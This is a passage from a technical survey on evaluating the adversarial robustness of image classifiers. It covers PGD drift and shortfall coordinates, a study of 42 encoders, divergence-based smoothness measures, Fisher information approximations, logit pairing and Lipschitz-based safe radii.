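Now let $D_1$ be the actual drop after one full-length step from the original image in the direction that the gradient suggests, and let $D_k$ be the largest drop found by PGD with $k$ steps. The one-step result counts as a candidate for $D_k$, so $D_k$ is never smaller than $D_1$. Dividing everything by $s$ gives three coordinates:

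$$\lambda=\frac{M}{s},\qquad \kappa=\frac{s-D_1}{s},\qquad \rho_k=\frac{D_k-D_1}{s}.$$

Slack, $\lambda$, is the clean margin divided by the predicted drop. Shortfall, $\kappa$, is the share of the predicted drop that the single step did not produce. Drift, $\rho_k$, is the extra drop that the attack produced by taking many steps and recomputing the gradient.

The margin left after the attack follows by substitution, since $M=\lambda s$ and $D_1=(1-\kappa)s$:

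$$M-D_k=M-D_1-(D_k-D_1)=s\,(\lambda+\kappa-1-\rho_k).$$

Because $s$ is positive, the image survives exactly when $\lambda+\kappa-1-\rho_k$ is positive. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies $M$, $s$, $D_1$ and $D_k$ by the same constant, so the coordinates don't change. This avoids the scale problem that makes logit margins hard to compare between networks.

Suppose an image has $\lambda=2$ and $\kappa=0.1$, and the predicted drop $s$ is 1.5 logits, so the clean margin is 3.0. Its margin might then fall as follows:

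| Attack | Drift ρ | λ + κ − 1 − ρ | Margin left, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | 1.1 | 1.65 |
| 10 steps | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 200 steps | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.15 |

The image survives the 10-step attack but fails under the 200-step attack. Slack and shortfall depend only on the clean image and the single step, so drift is the only coordinate that differs between the two attacks. The image fails because drift rises by 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 the image has to spare after 10 steps.

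The example also shows why slack can mislead. A slack of 2 means a straight-line estimate puts the boundary two radii away, but the attack found an adversarial example within one radius because the steepness at the original image poorly predicted the steepness elsewhere in the threat set.

Huang and colleagues saved the perturbations for 600 images to examine where the extra drop comes from. Drift had a correlation of 0.982 with the drop gained by moving sideways from the initial gradient direction. High drift therefore marks images on which the first gradient pointed the wrong way and the attack had to change direction. Such an attack could plausibly still be finding lower margins when its steps end.

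### The 42-encoder study

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on 42 pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They froze each encoder's weights and trained a linear classifier on top to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They then attacked 994 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, using a short attack of 10 steps and a long one of 200. Each attack used two step sizes, with five starts per step size.

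The survival rate is the share of correctly classified images whose margin over the fixed rival class stays positive after an attack. It differs slightly from robust accuracy because it leaves out natural errors and can miss a switch to some other class. Choosing the rival again after each attack gave a main correlation of 0.797, almost the same as with the fixed rival.

Survival for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, fell from 60.1% under 10 steps to 8.4% under 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer pretrained without labels, lost only 2.0 points. The table shows the median drift after 10 steps and the drop in survival between 10 and 200 steps for eight of the encoders.

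| Encoder | Median drift after 10 steps | Survival lost between 10 and 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.18 | 3.4 points |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.41 | 11.4 points |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 15.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 17.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.57 | 30.5 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 51.7 points |
| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 points |

Across all 42 encoders, median drift had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.811 with later loss (1 means two rankings agree completely), while the 10-step survival rate had a correlation of −0.006. The second result is not surprising, because an encoder with a low survival rate has little accuracy left to lose, and a high rate can mean either that the encoder resists the attack or that the attack needs more steps. For instance, under a standard cross-entropy attack on images each model had classified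 correctly, EfficientNet-B0 had 60.7% accuracy after 10 steps and 58.0% after 100. ConvNeXt-Small had a similar 55.5% after 10 steps but fell to 28.0% after 100.

Drift predicts later loss much better when it is divided by the predicted drop. The raw difference between the 10-step and one-step drops had a correlation of only 0.580 with later loss, and dividing it by the clean margin lowered the correlation to 0.488. Median slack had a correlation of −0.020 with later loss, so a large clean margin relative to the gradient did not indicate that an encoder would withstand the longer attack.

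Among the 40 encoders that kept at least 5% survival under a 50-step attack, shortfall predicted later loss surprisingly well, with a correlation of 0.776 compared with 0.805 for drift. Shortfall needs only one gradient and one step, so it provides much of the warning before anyone runs PGD. Drift still added information, with a correlation of 0.694 after controlling for shortfall. Shortfall's correlation after controlling for drift was 0.316, with a confidence interval that included zero.

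It is important to keep drift and shortfall separate because they can cancel. An image with $\lambda=2$ and $\kappa=\rho=0.1$ has the same margin left as one with $\lambda=2$ and $\kappa=\rho=0.9$. The difference between drift and shortfall had almost no correlation with later loss (−0.013), even though that difference and slack together determine whether an image survives the short attack.

Huang and colleagues followed such cases on five encoders, using images that had survived 200 attack steps. When they extended the attack to 500 steps, 79 of the 283 images with high shortfall and high drift failed, while none of the 478 images with low shortfall and low drift did.

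Drift is most obviously useful for deciding which models to attack for longer. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. If a laboratory could run the long attack on only 11 encoders and chose those with the highest drift, all 11 would be among these 17. Choosing those with the highest survival rate would find only 5 of the 17, about the same as choosing at random.

Several repeat tests support the ranking. The correlation was 0.882 on 11 other encoders, 0.819 with an ℓ∞ threat set, and 0.905 on eight encoders with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It was 0.717 when the short attack used a single start per step size. But the 42 encoders are not independent, since many belong to the same families. When Huang and colleagues resampled whole families, the 95% interval for the main correlation ran from 0.423 to 0.945, so the strength of the relation is quite uncertain.

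Average loss curves may be much less informative than these image-by-image records. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two adversarially trained models whose average loss rose almost identically over 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.1. At a radius of 0.2, their robust accuracies differed by nearly 60 points. This comparison doesn't contradict the drift result, because it changes the radius instead of the attack effort.

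### Using the coordinates to explain a repair

The coordinates can also show why a change to a model helped. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the Swin-B encoder with two methods, both adding a small number of trainable weights. One method penalised departures from a linear loss surface, and the other penalised drift and discouraged any fall in slack.

The straight-line method reduced median drift by 1.015, compared with 0.541 for the other method. It also reduced median slack by 0.601, while the other method left slack almost unchanged. However, survival under 50 steps rose by only 7.5 points with the straight-line method, compared with 25.7 points with the other. A researcher looking only at drift would therefore have chosen the method that improved survival less. The comparison was not entirely even, because the straight-line method trained with an ℓ∞ threat set and the evaluation used ℓ2.

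### Small radii, ordinary encoders and missing gradients

The radii in the 42-encoder study were very small. The ℓ∞ radius was 0.375/255, about a twentieth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius and less than half of one pixel level, so rounding the attacked image to whole levels would restore the original. Huang and colleagues chose these radii so that a reasonable number of images would survive the short attack, since an encoder with no surviving images cannot collapse further. As the ℓ∞ radius increased, the correlation fell steadily, from 0.842 at 0.25/255 to 0.388 at 1/255, where the median encoder kept only 6% of its images after 10 steps.

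Testing at larger radii requires robust models, but there is little evidence on them because the main pool consisted of ordinary pretrained encoders. Huang and colleagues also tested four robust encoders at the ℓ2 radius of 0.25, and none lost any images between 10 and 200 steps. Their median slack was 4.27 to 39.18 higher than that of matching ordinary encoders, so even a large rise in drift would have left most images correctly classified. Because none of the robust encoders collapsed, this test can't show whether drift would rank robust models at the radii where people normally compare them.

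The coordinates are undefined when the gradient at the clean image is zero, because $s$ is then zero as well. Huang and colleagues excluded such images, along with any whose gradient was too small to compute reliably. This seriously limits the use of the coordinates for detecting gradient masking, since a missing gradient is one of the clearest symptoms of masking. Using the gradient of a logit margin avoids some of these cases. Multiplying the cat network's logits by 100 made its cross-entropy gradient vanish, but it would make the margin gradient 100 times larger. A defence that rounds its input would still produce zero gradients.

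The study also uses PGD as the reference for measuring collapse. The 200-step attack does not always show the full collapse, since ViT-B/16 fell further, to 5.9%, under 500 steps. The ranking of encoders by loss was almost the same with either reference (a correlation of 0.996), but both references are versions of one attack and could miss the same weaknesses.

Huang and colleagues also compared their PGD with AutoAttack on eight encoders, and PGD lowered the margin more on 68–89% of images. This is weak evidence about which attack breaks more images, because their PGD was designed to lower the margin over one fixed rival as far as possible, whereas AutoAttack is designed to produce any wrong label.

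*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that PGD with a fixed step size often starts to cycle when an image is robust within an ℓ∞ threat set. Once the attack returns to exactly an earlier point, it will repeat the same path forever, so the evaluator can stop without changing the result. On several ImageNet models, stopping then cut the number of steps by a factor of about ten.

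Once a run enters a cycle, more steps will not change its result, but another starting point or attack might still succeed. Low drift does not rule this out either. For example, a thousand steps of PGD barely changed the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network, but AutoAttack later lowered it.

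## Measuring smoothness by the divergence between predictions

The margins used so far compare the true class with one other class, whereas the KL divergence compares the predicted probabilities of all classes. A network is locally smooth around an image if the divergence between its prediction on that image and its prediction on every other image in the threat set is low. Researchers use this divergence both as a training penalty and as a diagnostic, but a network can have a very low divergence without being robust.

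### Local distributional smoothness

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced a measure that they named local distributional smoothness:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(x)=-\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big).$$

Local distributional smoothness is the negative of the largest divergence between predictions that any change to the input of length up to $\varepsilon$ can cause. A perfectly smooth network scores zero, and more sensitive networks score lower. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) drops the minus sign, so anyone comparing published values needs to check which version each paper uses. Below, $D_{\max}(x)$ stands for the positive version, where lower means smoother.

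The measure uses the network's prediction on the clean image in place of the true label, so it can be computed for unlabeled images. Miyato and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary images, especially when few training images had labels, and achieved it by adding the average of $D_{\max}$ to the training loss. With all the CIFAR-10 labels available, this cut the test error from 6.67% to 5.81%.

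The penalty in TRADES is the same quantity, usually with an ℓ∞ threat set instead of an ℓ2 one. Zhang and colleagues point out that it could also use unlabelled images. When updating the weights, Miyato and colleagues treat the clean prediction as a fixed target and move only the attacked prediction towards it, whereas TRADES adjusts both. The TRADES penalty can therefore directly lower the clean margin, which is the effect that Kim and colleagues found.

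Ordinary adversarial training also smooths a network. *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) shows that for a small perturbation radius, the worst-case loss is roughly the clean loss plus a penalty on the loss gradient, and argues that TRADES smooths more strongly.

### The procedure and two worked cases

To estimate $D_{\max}$ for one image:

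1. Compute the clean prediction $p(x)$ and keep it as the reference.
2. Start from a random point near $x$, as TRADES does.
3. Take gradient steps that increase the divergence, and return to the threat set after each.
4. Keep the largest divergence found over all steps and restarts.
5. Record the clean probability margin, and whether the label changed anywhere along the way.

Suppose a two-class network gives one image a confident prediction and another a borderline one, and an attack changes both.

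| | Confident image | Borderline image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Attacked prediction | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| Does the label change? | No | Yes |
| KL divergence, clean prediction first | 0.226 | 0.020 |
| KL divergence, attacked prediction first | 0.311 | 0.020 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.063 | 0.005 |

For the confident image, the clean-first divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)=0.365-0.139=0.226$. This is eleven times the divergence of the borderline image, yet only the borderline image changes label, so the divergence alone is not enough to determine whether the attack succeeded.

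### Choosing the divergence, the attack and the summary

The order of the two predictions matters most when the clean prediction is very confident. If (0.999, 0.001) becomes (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.69 nats with the clean prediction first and 2.76 with the attacked prediction first. The second value is larger because it divides by the tiny clean probability of the second class. Miyato and colleagues put the clean prediction first, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the TRADES penalty with the attacked prediction first. Zhang and colleagues say that either order works for training, but a comparison of two networks has to use the same order for both.

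The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the question. It compares each prediction with their average $a=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,a)+\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,a).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever prediction comes first and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. When a prediction changes from (0.9999, 0.0001) to (0.0001, 0.9999), the KL divergence is 9.2 nats, about 460 times its value for the borderline image's change of label.

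The attack's loss function should match the purpose of the measurement. An attack that maximises the divergence searches for the largest change in the prediction, which may be an improvement. For example, changing a three-class prediction from (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) gives a divergence of 0.69 but only raises the network's confidence in its original label, while changing it to (0.47, 0.48, 0.05) changes the label with a divergence of just 0.002. An attack that maximises the divergence would select the first change, which is harmless. The documentation of a widely used attack library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), warns that Miyato and colleagues' perturbation is not intended to cause misclassification. Maximising the divergence may also explain why the attack inside TRADES corrected more labels than it broke in the unstable runs that Li and colleagues studied.

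An evaluator who wants both quantities should therefore run two attacks, one on the divergence and one on the margin. Computing the divergence from the logits of an ordinary PGD run avoids a separate attack, but it probably underestimates $D_{\max}$ because that run optimizes a different objective.

Papers usually report the mean divergence over images, which can hide a small share of vulnerable images. Suppose every image has a divergence of 0.10 in one network, while in another 95% of images have 0.02 and the other 5% have 1.62. Both means are 0.10, but the 99th percentiles are 0.10 and 1.62. An upper percentile is also less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme values. A count of changed labels is still needed, because neither statistic measures how many predictions changed class.

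### When a small divergence rules out a change of label

A low enough divergence guarantees that the label stays the same, and the clean margin determines how low it must be. Let $p$ be the predicted class probabilities for the clean image and $q$ those for an altered image. Let $a$ be the class predicted for the clean image, and let the clean margin $m$ be the probability of $a$ under $p$ minus the next highest probability.

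Suppose the label changes from $a$ to another class $c$. Then $q_c\ge q_a$, whereas $p_a-p_c\ge m$. Combining the two gives

$$(p_a-q_a)+(q_c-p_c)\ge m,$$

so the absolute changes in these two probabilities add up to at least $m$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates the total change to the divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(\sum_i|p_i-q_i|\Big)^2\ \ge\ \tfrac12m^2.$$

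The label therefore cannot change while the divergence is below $m^2/2$. The total change between two predictions does not depend on their order, so the bound holds for both versions of the KL divergence. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the same argument gives a bound of $m^2/8$.

The confident image has a margin of 0.8, so its threshold is 0.32, and its divergence of 0.226 is below that. The borderline image has a margin of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.005, which its divergence of 0.020 exceeds. The bound is slightly conservative. Moving the confident image to (0.5, 0.5) takes a divergence of 0.368, so a value between 0.32 and 0.368 would exceed the threshold without changing the predicted class.

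For a single altered image the bound is pointless, since anyone can run the network and read the label. It becomes valuable when it covers every image in the threat set at once, which requires

$$D_{\max}(x)<\tfrac12m^2.$$

An attack can't establish this, because the largest divergence it finds is only a lower bound on $D_{\max}$. If an attack on the confident image finds 0.226, some other image in the threat set may still have a divergence of 0.5 and a different label. A guarantee needs an upper bound on $D_{\max}$, for example from a certified limit on how fast the network's output can change. Without one, a low estimate of $D_{\max}$, like a high accuracy under attack, may only mean that the attack missed worse images.

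### The Fisher information approximation

For very small changes, a formula can replace the search. Write $\delta$ for the change to the image and $g_i=\nabla_x\ln p_i(x)$ for the gradient of each log-probability. A second-order expansion gives

$$\ln p_i(x+\delta)\approx\ln p_i(x)+g_i^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H_i\,\delta,$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Substituting this into the KL divergence leaves two terms. The linear one is $-\sum_ip_i\,g_i^{\top}\delta$. Since $p_ig_i=\nabla p_i$ and the probabilities always sum to 1, these gradients cancel and the term vanishes. In the quadratic term,

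$$H_i=\frac{\nabla^2p_i}{p_i}-g_ig_i^{\top}.$$

Weighting by $p_i$ and summing makes the first part cancel for the same reason. What remains is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,\qquad F=\sum_ip_i\,g_ig_i^{\top}.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the image. The image change of ℓ2 norm $\varepsilon$ that most increases the divergence lies along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, so the maximum divergence is $D_{\max}\approx\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$.

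With two classes, $F$ has a simple form. If $w$ is the gradient of the logit margin and $p$ is the probability of one class, then

$$F=p(1-p)\,ww^{\top},\qquad D_{\max}\approx\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

Miyato and colleagues' 2015 paper gives this result for logistic regression. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a predicted probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.0001 at 0.9999. As the softmax saturates, the approximate divergence shrinks towards zero, even if the logits change steeply with the input.

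The effect is severe for the confident image, whose logit margin is $\ln 9$, or 2.20, before the attack and 0.41 after it. Multiplying every logit by ten does not move the decision boundary, but it makes $\lambda_1$ about three million times smaller. The gradient $w$ becomes ten times as long, which on its own would make $F$ a hundred times larger, but $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.09 to about $3\times10^{-10}$.

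The approximation is also less accurate for the rescaled network. For the original network, it gives 0.144 for the confident image, where the exact divergence is 0.226, and it is nearly exact for the borderline image. For the rescaled network, it gives $5\times10^{-8}$ for the confident image, where the exact divergence is 0.017. The formula describes the curvature at the clean image, and this attack moves the image out of the flat region around that point.

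### Random changes against the worst change

Some researchers measure or encourage smoothness with random noise, which needs no gradients, but the average divergence under random changes can be tiny even when the worst case is large. In the Fisher approximation, the average divergence for random changes of length $\varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions is $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$ times the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by $n$. With $K$ classes, at most $K-1$ eigenvalues are above zero. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 3,072 pixel values, the worst divergence is therefore at least 3,072/9, or about 341, times the average.

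Miyato and colleagues find the worst direction by power iteration. They pick a random direction, take a small step along it, compute the gradient of the divergence there and use that gradient as the new direction. Each repeat multiplies the direction by $F$, so the component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 and the direction starts as an equal mixture of the two eigenvectors, the proportions are 9 to 1 after one repeat and 81 to 1 after two. In the 2017 experiments, using one repeat instead of a random direction greatly changed the smoothness of the trained networks, and further repeats changed it very little. Miyato and colleagues caution that one repeat may not be enough for other networks or data.

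Noise is also a poor substitute for an attack during training. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method that penalised changes in the output under random Gaussian noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% under twenty-step PGD, compared with 56.61% for TRADES.

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, made a similar comparison using random crops, flips and other alterations. To adversarial training they added a penalty on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between predictions for two altered versions of each image. When they applied the penalty to unattacked versions, clean accuracy rose from 85.41% to 88.01%, but accuracy under hundred-step PGD fell from 55.18% to 53.11%. Accuracy under PGD rose to 56.38% when they attacked both versions first, but fell to 53.20% when they attacked only one.

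Random sampling does support one kind of statistical claim. If a share $s$ of the threat set changes the label, the chance that $n$ independent random draws all miss it is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$s=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. After 100 draws with no failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of possible changes alter the label. After the 10,000 draws that Carlini and colleagues recommend, the limit is 0.03%.

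This limits only how common failures are, but an attacker needs just one. Suppose a linear classifier's decision boundary lies halfway between a CIFAR-10 image and the edge of the ℓ2 threat set around it. One step along the gradient crosses the boundary. A random change as long as the set's radius crosses it with a probability of about $10^{-194}$, so no feasible number of random draws would reveal the weakness.

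### A Fisher-based robustness measure from 2026

In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed TRADES, propose $\lambda_1$ as a robustness measure that doesn't depend on any attack. They report the average of $\lambda_1$ over a set of images, which should be lower for more robust models, and the average of $1/\lambda_1$, which should be higher.

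They tested four CIFAR-10 networks they had trained on adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for small changes to an image that alter the predicted label. The attack columns give each twenty-step attack's success rate on correctly classified images.

| Network | Average λ₁ | Average 1/λ₁ | Carlini-Wagner success | PGD success, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
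| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG16 has the best result in every column, but the order of the other networks varies between columns. The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, has the second-lowest average $\lambda_1$, yet PGD succeeds against it more often than against any other network. Zhang, Li and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained on a different attack. That may explain the low robustness, but the adversarial examples still exist, and a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on an attack ought to reflect them.

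A comparison of ResNet18 before and after this training has the same problem. The average Fisher measure $\lambda_1$ fell by 66%, from 2.38 to 0.82, and the success rate of the weaker attack, Carlini-Wagner, also fell, from 93.64% to 29.60%. However, PGD still succeeded on 86.67% of images.

The two summaries also rank ResNet18 and the transformer in opposite orders of robustness, although both come from the same eigenvalues. Averaging reciprocals gives very large weight to images on which the network is very confident. If three images have $\lambda_1=1$ and a fourth has $\lambda_1=0.00001$, the average reciprocal is about 25,000. VGG16's figure of 97,685.6 probably reflects a few saturated predictions more than it reflects a typical image. Zhang, Li and colleagues regard high confidence as a sign of a stable region, but rescaling the logits can also raise confidence.

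They also derive an upper bound on $\lambda_1$ from the steepness of the logits, where $J$ is the matrix of logit gradients:

$$\lambda_1\le2\max_kp_k(1-p_k)\,\|J\|_2^2.$$

The main text omits the factor of 2, which the proof in the appendix includes. The factor is needed because, when two classes each have probability 0.5, the matrix that multiplies the logit gradients has a largest eigenvalue of 0.5, while $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. Using such bounds, the paper predicts that VGG16 would be the second-least robust of the four designs, but VGG16 was the most robust in the CIFAR-10 test.

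They estimate $\lambda_1$ from the network's outputs along random directions when its gradients are unavailable. On a set of chest X-rays the estimate was 0.0056, compared with 5.95 with gradients, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.0032, compared with 0.73. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to the worst one, so underestimates of this size are expected. In a separate simulation with 10,000 dimensions and ten classes, the best of 1,000 random directions gave an estimate below 1% of the true eigenvalue.

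On ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, computing $\lambda_1$ from gradients took about three times as long as running PGD, so avoiding attacks did not save time either. The study includes no models from RobustBench, so it doesn't show whether the measure would rank networks that resist strong attacks.

### Constant classifiers and rescaled logits

A network that gives every image the same prediction has zero divergence everywhere, but on CIFAR-10 it would be right only 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues analyse a problem in which labels alternate along a line, in intervals as wide as the attacker's radius. The classifier that is always right on clean inputs is wrong on every attacked input. A constant classifier is wrong half the time on both clean and attacked inputs, so it has better robust accuracy. As the weight on the TRADES penalty grows without limit, training on this problem tends towards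 the constant classifier.

Untrained networks come close to this extreme. Miyato and colleagues (2015) report almost perfect smoothness for them, because their predictions are nearly uniform around every input. They also note that other methods can make a network very smooth by flattening its predictions everywhere, which lowers accuracy, and that high smoothness does not imply a good decision boundary. A divergence is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

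Temperature causes a less obvious problem. The temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax, so a high temperature makes predictions less confident and a low one makes them more confident. Like any rescaling of the logits, it leaves the labels alone, but it changes the divergence, as the two worked cases show:

| Temperature | Confident image (label kept) | Borderline image (label changed) |
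|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 1.53 |

Raising the temperature to 10 makes the network look much smoother on both images. Lowering it to 0.1 makes the network look smoother on the image it classifies confidently and far less smooth on the borderline one, which reverses the order of the two images. Two networks that make identical decisions can therefore have very different average divergences. Because adversarially trained networks tend to be underconfident, Tack and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 in their penalty, so the divergences they computed are not comparable with those computed at a temperature of 1.

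Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, prove a related result for two classes. Suppose two networks predict the same labels throughout the threat set, and one always has higher entropy (more evenly spread probabilities). If an attack changes the label, the higher-entropy network never has the larger divergence. They see this as an advantage for training because the penalty is easier to reduce, and rewarding high entropy during TRADES training improved accuracy under AutoAttack. However, it makes divergence less reliable as a measurement, because the higher-entropy network can have a lower divergence while making exactly the same errors.

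Defensive distillation is a practical example. It trains a network on another network's predictions, softened by a high temperature. Helland and VanHoudnos class it as a smoothing method but note that it is ineffective as a defence, and Pintor and colleagues confirmed its ineffectiveness in tests.

A partial remedy is to divide each divergence by its Pinsker threshold, $m^2/2$. The ratio still varies with temperature, but it is always at least 1 when the label has changed. At a temperature of 1, the ratio is 0.71 for the confident image and 4.0 for the borderline one, which puts them in the right order.

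### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a defence that trains on both clean and attacked images and penalises the distance between their logits. In the cat example, the clean logits are (3, 1, 0) and the attacked logits are (1.5, 2, 0), so the distance is $\sqrt{1.5^2+1^2}$, or 1.80. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kannan and colleagues reported that the method raised accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%, the best result at the time.

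Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked a network trained this way and reduced its accuracy to 0.6% (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). They used a targeted attack, in which the attacker aims for one particular wrong label, because the original claim was about such attacks. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could use the same images, so the network's accuracy under untargeted attack is at most 0.6%.

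The logit pairing penalty only compares logits at the images that the training attack finds. If that attack is weak, training can bring the logits closer at those images and leave large differences elsewhere in the threat set. TRADES also depends on its attack, though it searches for the largest divergence, whereas logit pairing attacks the true label and then penalises the distance at the resulting image. Li and colleagues found masking in some TRADES runs, which shows that TRADES carries this risk too.

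Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that need less computation and use no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two separate clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), both seemed to improve robustness, which was surprising because the paired images often belong to different classes. One likely reason is that both penalties shrink the differences between logits, much as a higher temperature does, so the predicted probabilities change less even if the decision boundary stays in place.

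*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach and colleagues, 2018) tested all three methods. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing made it harder for gradient attacks to find adversarial examples but provided no real robustness. Adversarial logit pairing improved robustness only slightly over ordinary adversarial training, much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. The measured accuracies depended heavily on the PGD settings, so Mosbach and colleagues recommend trying a grid of settings with many random restarts.

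## Measuring steepness with gradients and Lipschitz constants

A divergence measures how far a prediction moves within the threat set, while steepness measures how much an output changes per unit of distance. An evaluator with a proven upper bound on steepness can calculate a distance within which no attack can succeed, without running any attacks. Such a bound is hard to obtain, and many published steepness figures come from sampling or searching, which can miss the steepest points.

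### Input gradients

An input gradient lists how fast some output of the network changes as each pixel value changes. The output can be the loss, a logit or a probability, and a reported gradient norm means little unless the paper says which. The documentation of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* distinguishes the three. The distinction matters because scaling up the logits can make the loss gradient vanish while making the gradient of the logit margin larger, as the rescaled cat network showed.

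The gradient's norm also has to match the threat set, as it did for the margin-drop coordinates. It is the Euclidean length for ℓ2 and the sum of the absolute values for ℓ∞. If each of the 3,072 entries of a margin gradient is 0.05, the Euclidean length is only 2.8, but the entries add up to 154. Changing every input value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the margin would reduce it by about 4.8 if the slope holds, which is enough to make a margin of 3 negative.

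One backward pass through the network gives the exact gradient at one image. Evaluators can average the gradient's norm over the test set, as Talluri's masking signal does with the loss gradient. This average measures the slope only at the original images, and an attacker can move to points where the slope is different.

### A safe radius from the margin

The local Lipschitz constant covers those other places. Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts for $x$, let $j$ be a rival, and let $g_j=z_c-z_j$ be the logit margin between them. The constant is the steepest slope of $g_j$ anywhere within a distance $R$ of the image:

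$$L_j=\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla g_j(x')\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Many networks use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero and so create kinks where no gradient exists. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that the steepest one-sided slope can replace the gradient at these kinks.

A safe radius follows in two steps, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, set out briefly. Take any change $\delta$ no longer than $R$. By the mean value theorem, some point on the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ has a gradient that accounts for the whole change in the margin:

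$$g_j(x+\delta)=g_j(x)+\nabla g_j(x+s\delta)^{\top}\delta\quad\text{for some } s\in[0,1].$$

Hölder's inequality then limits the last term to the size of the gradient times the size of the change, so

$$g_j(x+\delta)\ \ge\ g_j(x)-L_j\|\delta\|_p.$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p<g_j(x)/L_j$. Rival $j$ therefore cannot overtake the predicted class within a radius of $\min(g_j(x)/L_j,\,R)$.

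With a margin of 3 and a constant of 6, the radius is 0.5. If the constant holds only within $R=0.3$, the certified radius is 0.3, because the margin might fall more steeply beyond that distance. Multiplying every logit by ten gives a margin of 30 and a constant of 60, which leaves the radius at 0.5, so the radius doesn't have the scale problem that affects raw margins and divergences.

The evaluator has to divide the logit gap by its Lipschitz constant for every rival class and keep the smallest radius. Suppose "dog" trails the predicted class by 3 logits with a constant of 6, which gives a radius of 0.5, and "frog" trails by 4 logits with a constant of 10, which gives 0.4. Frog limits the safe radius to 0.4, even though it scores lower than dog on the clean image.

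Some papers bound the change in the whole vector of logits instead of the change in one margin. Two logits can move in opposite directions, so the margin may change by more than that bound. To allow for this, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* divides the radius by a further $\sqrt2$ for ℓ2 changes and by 2 for ℓ∞ changes.

### Estimates that are too low and bounds that are too high

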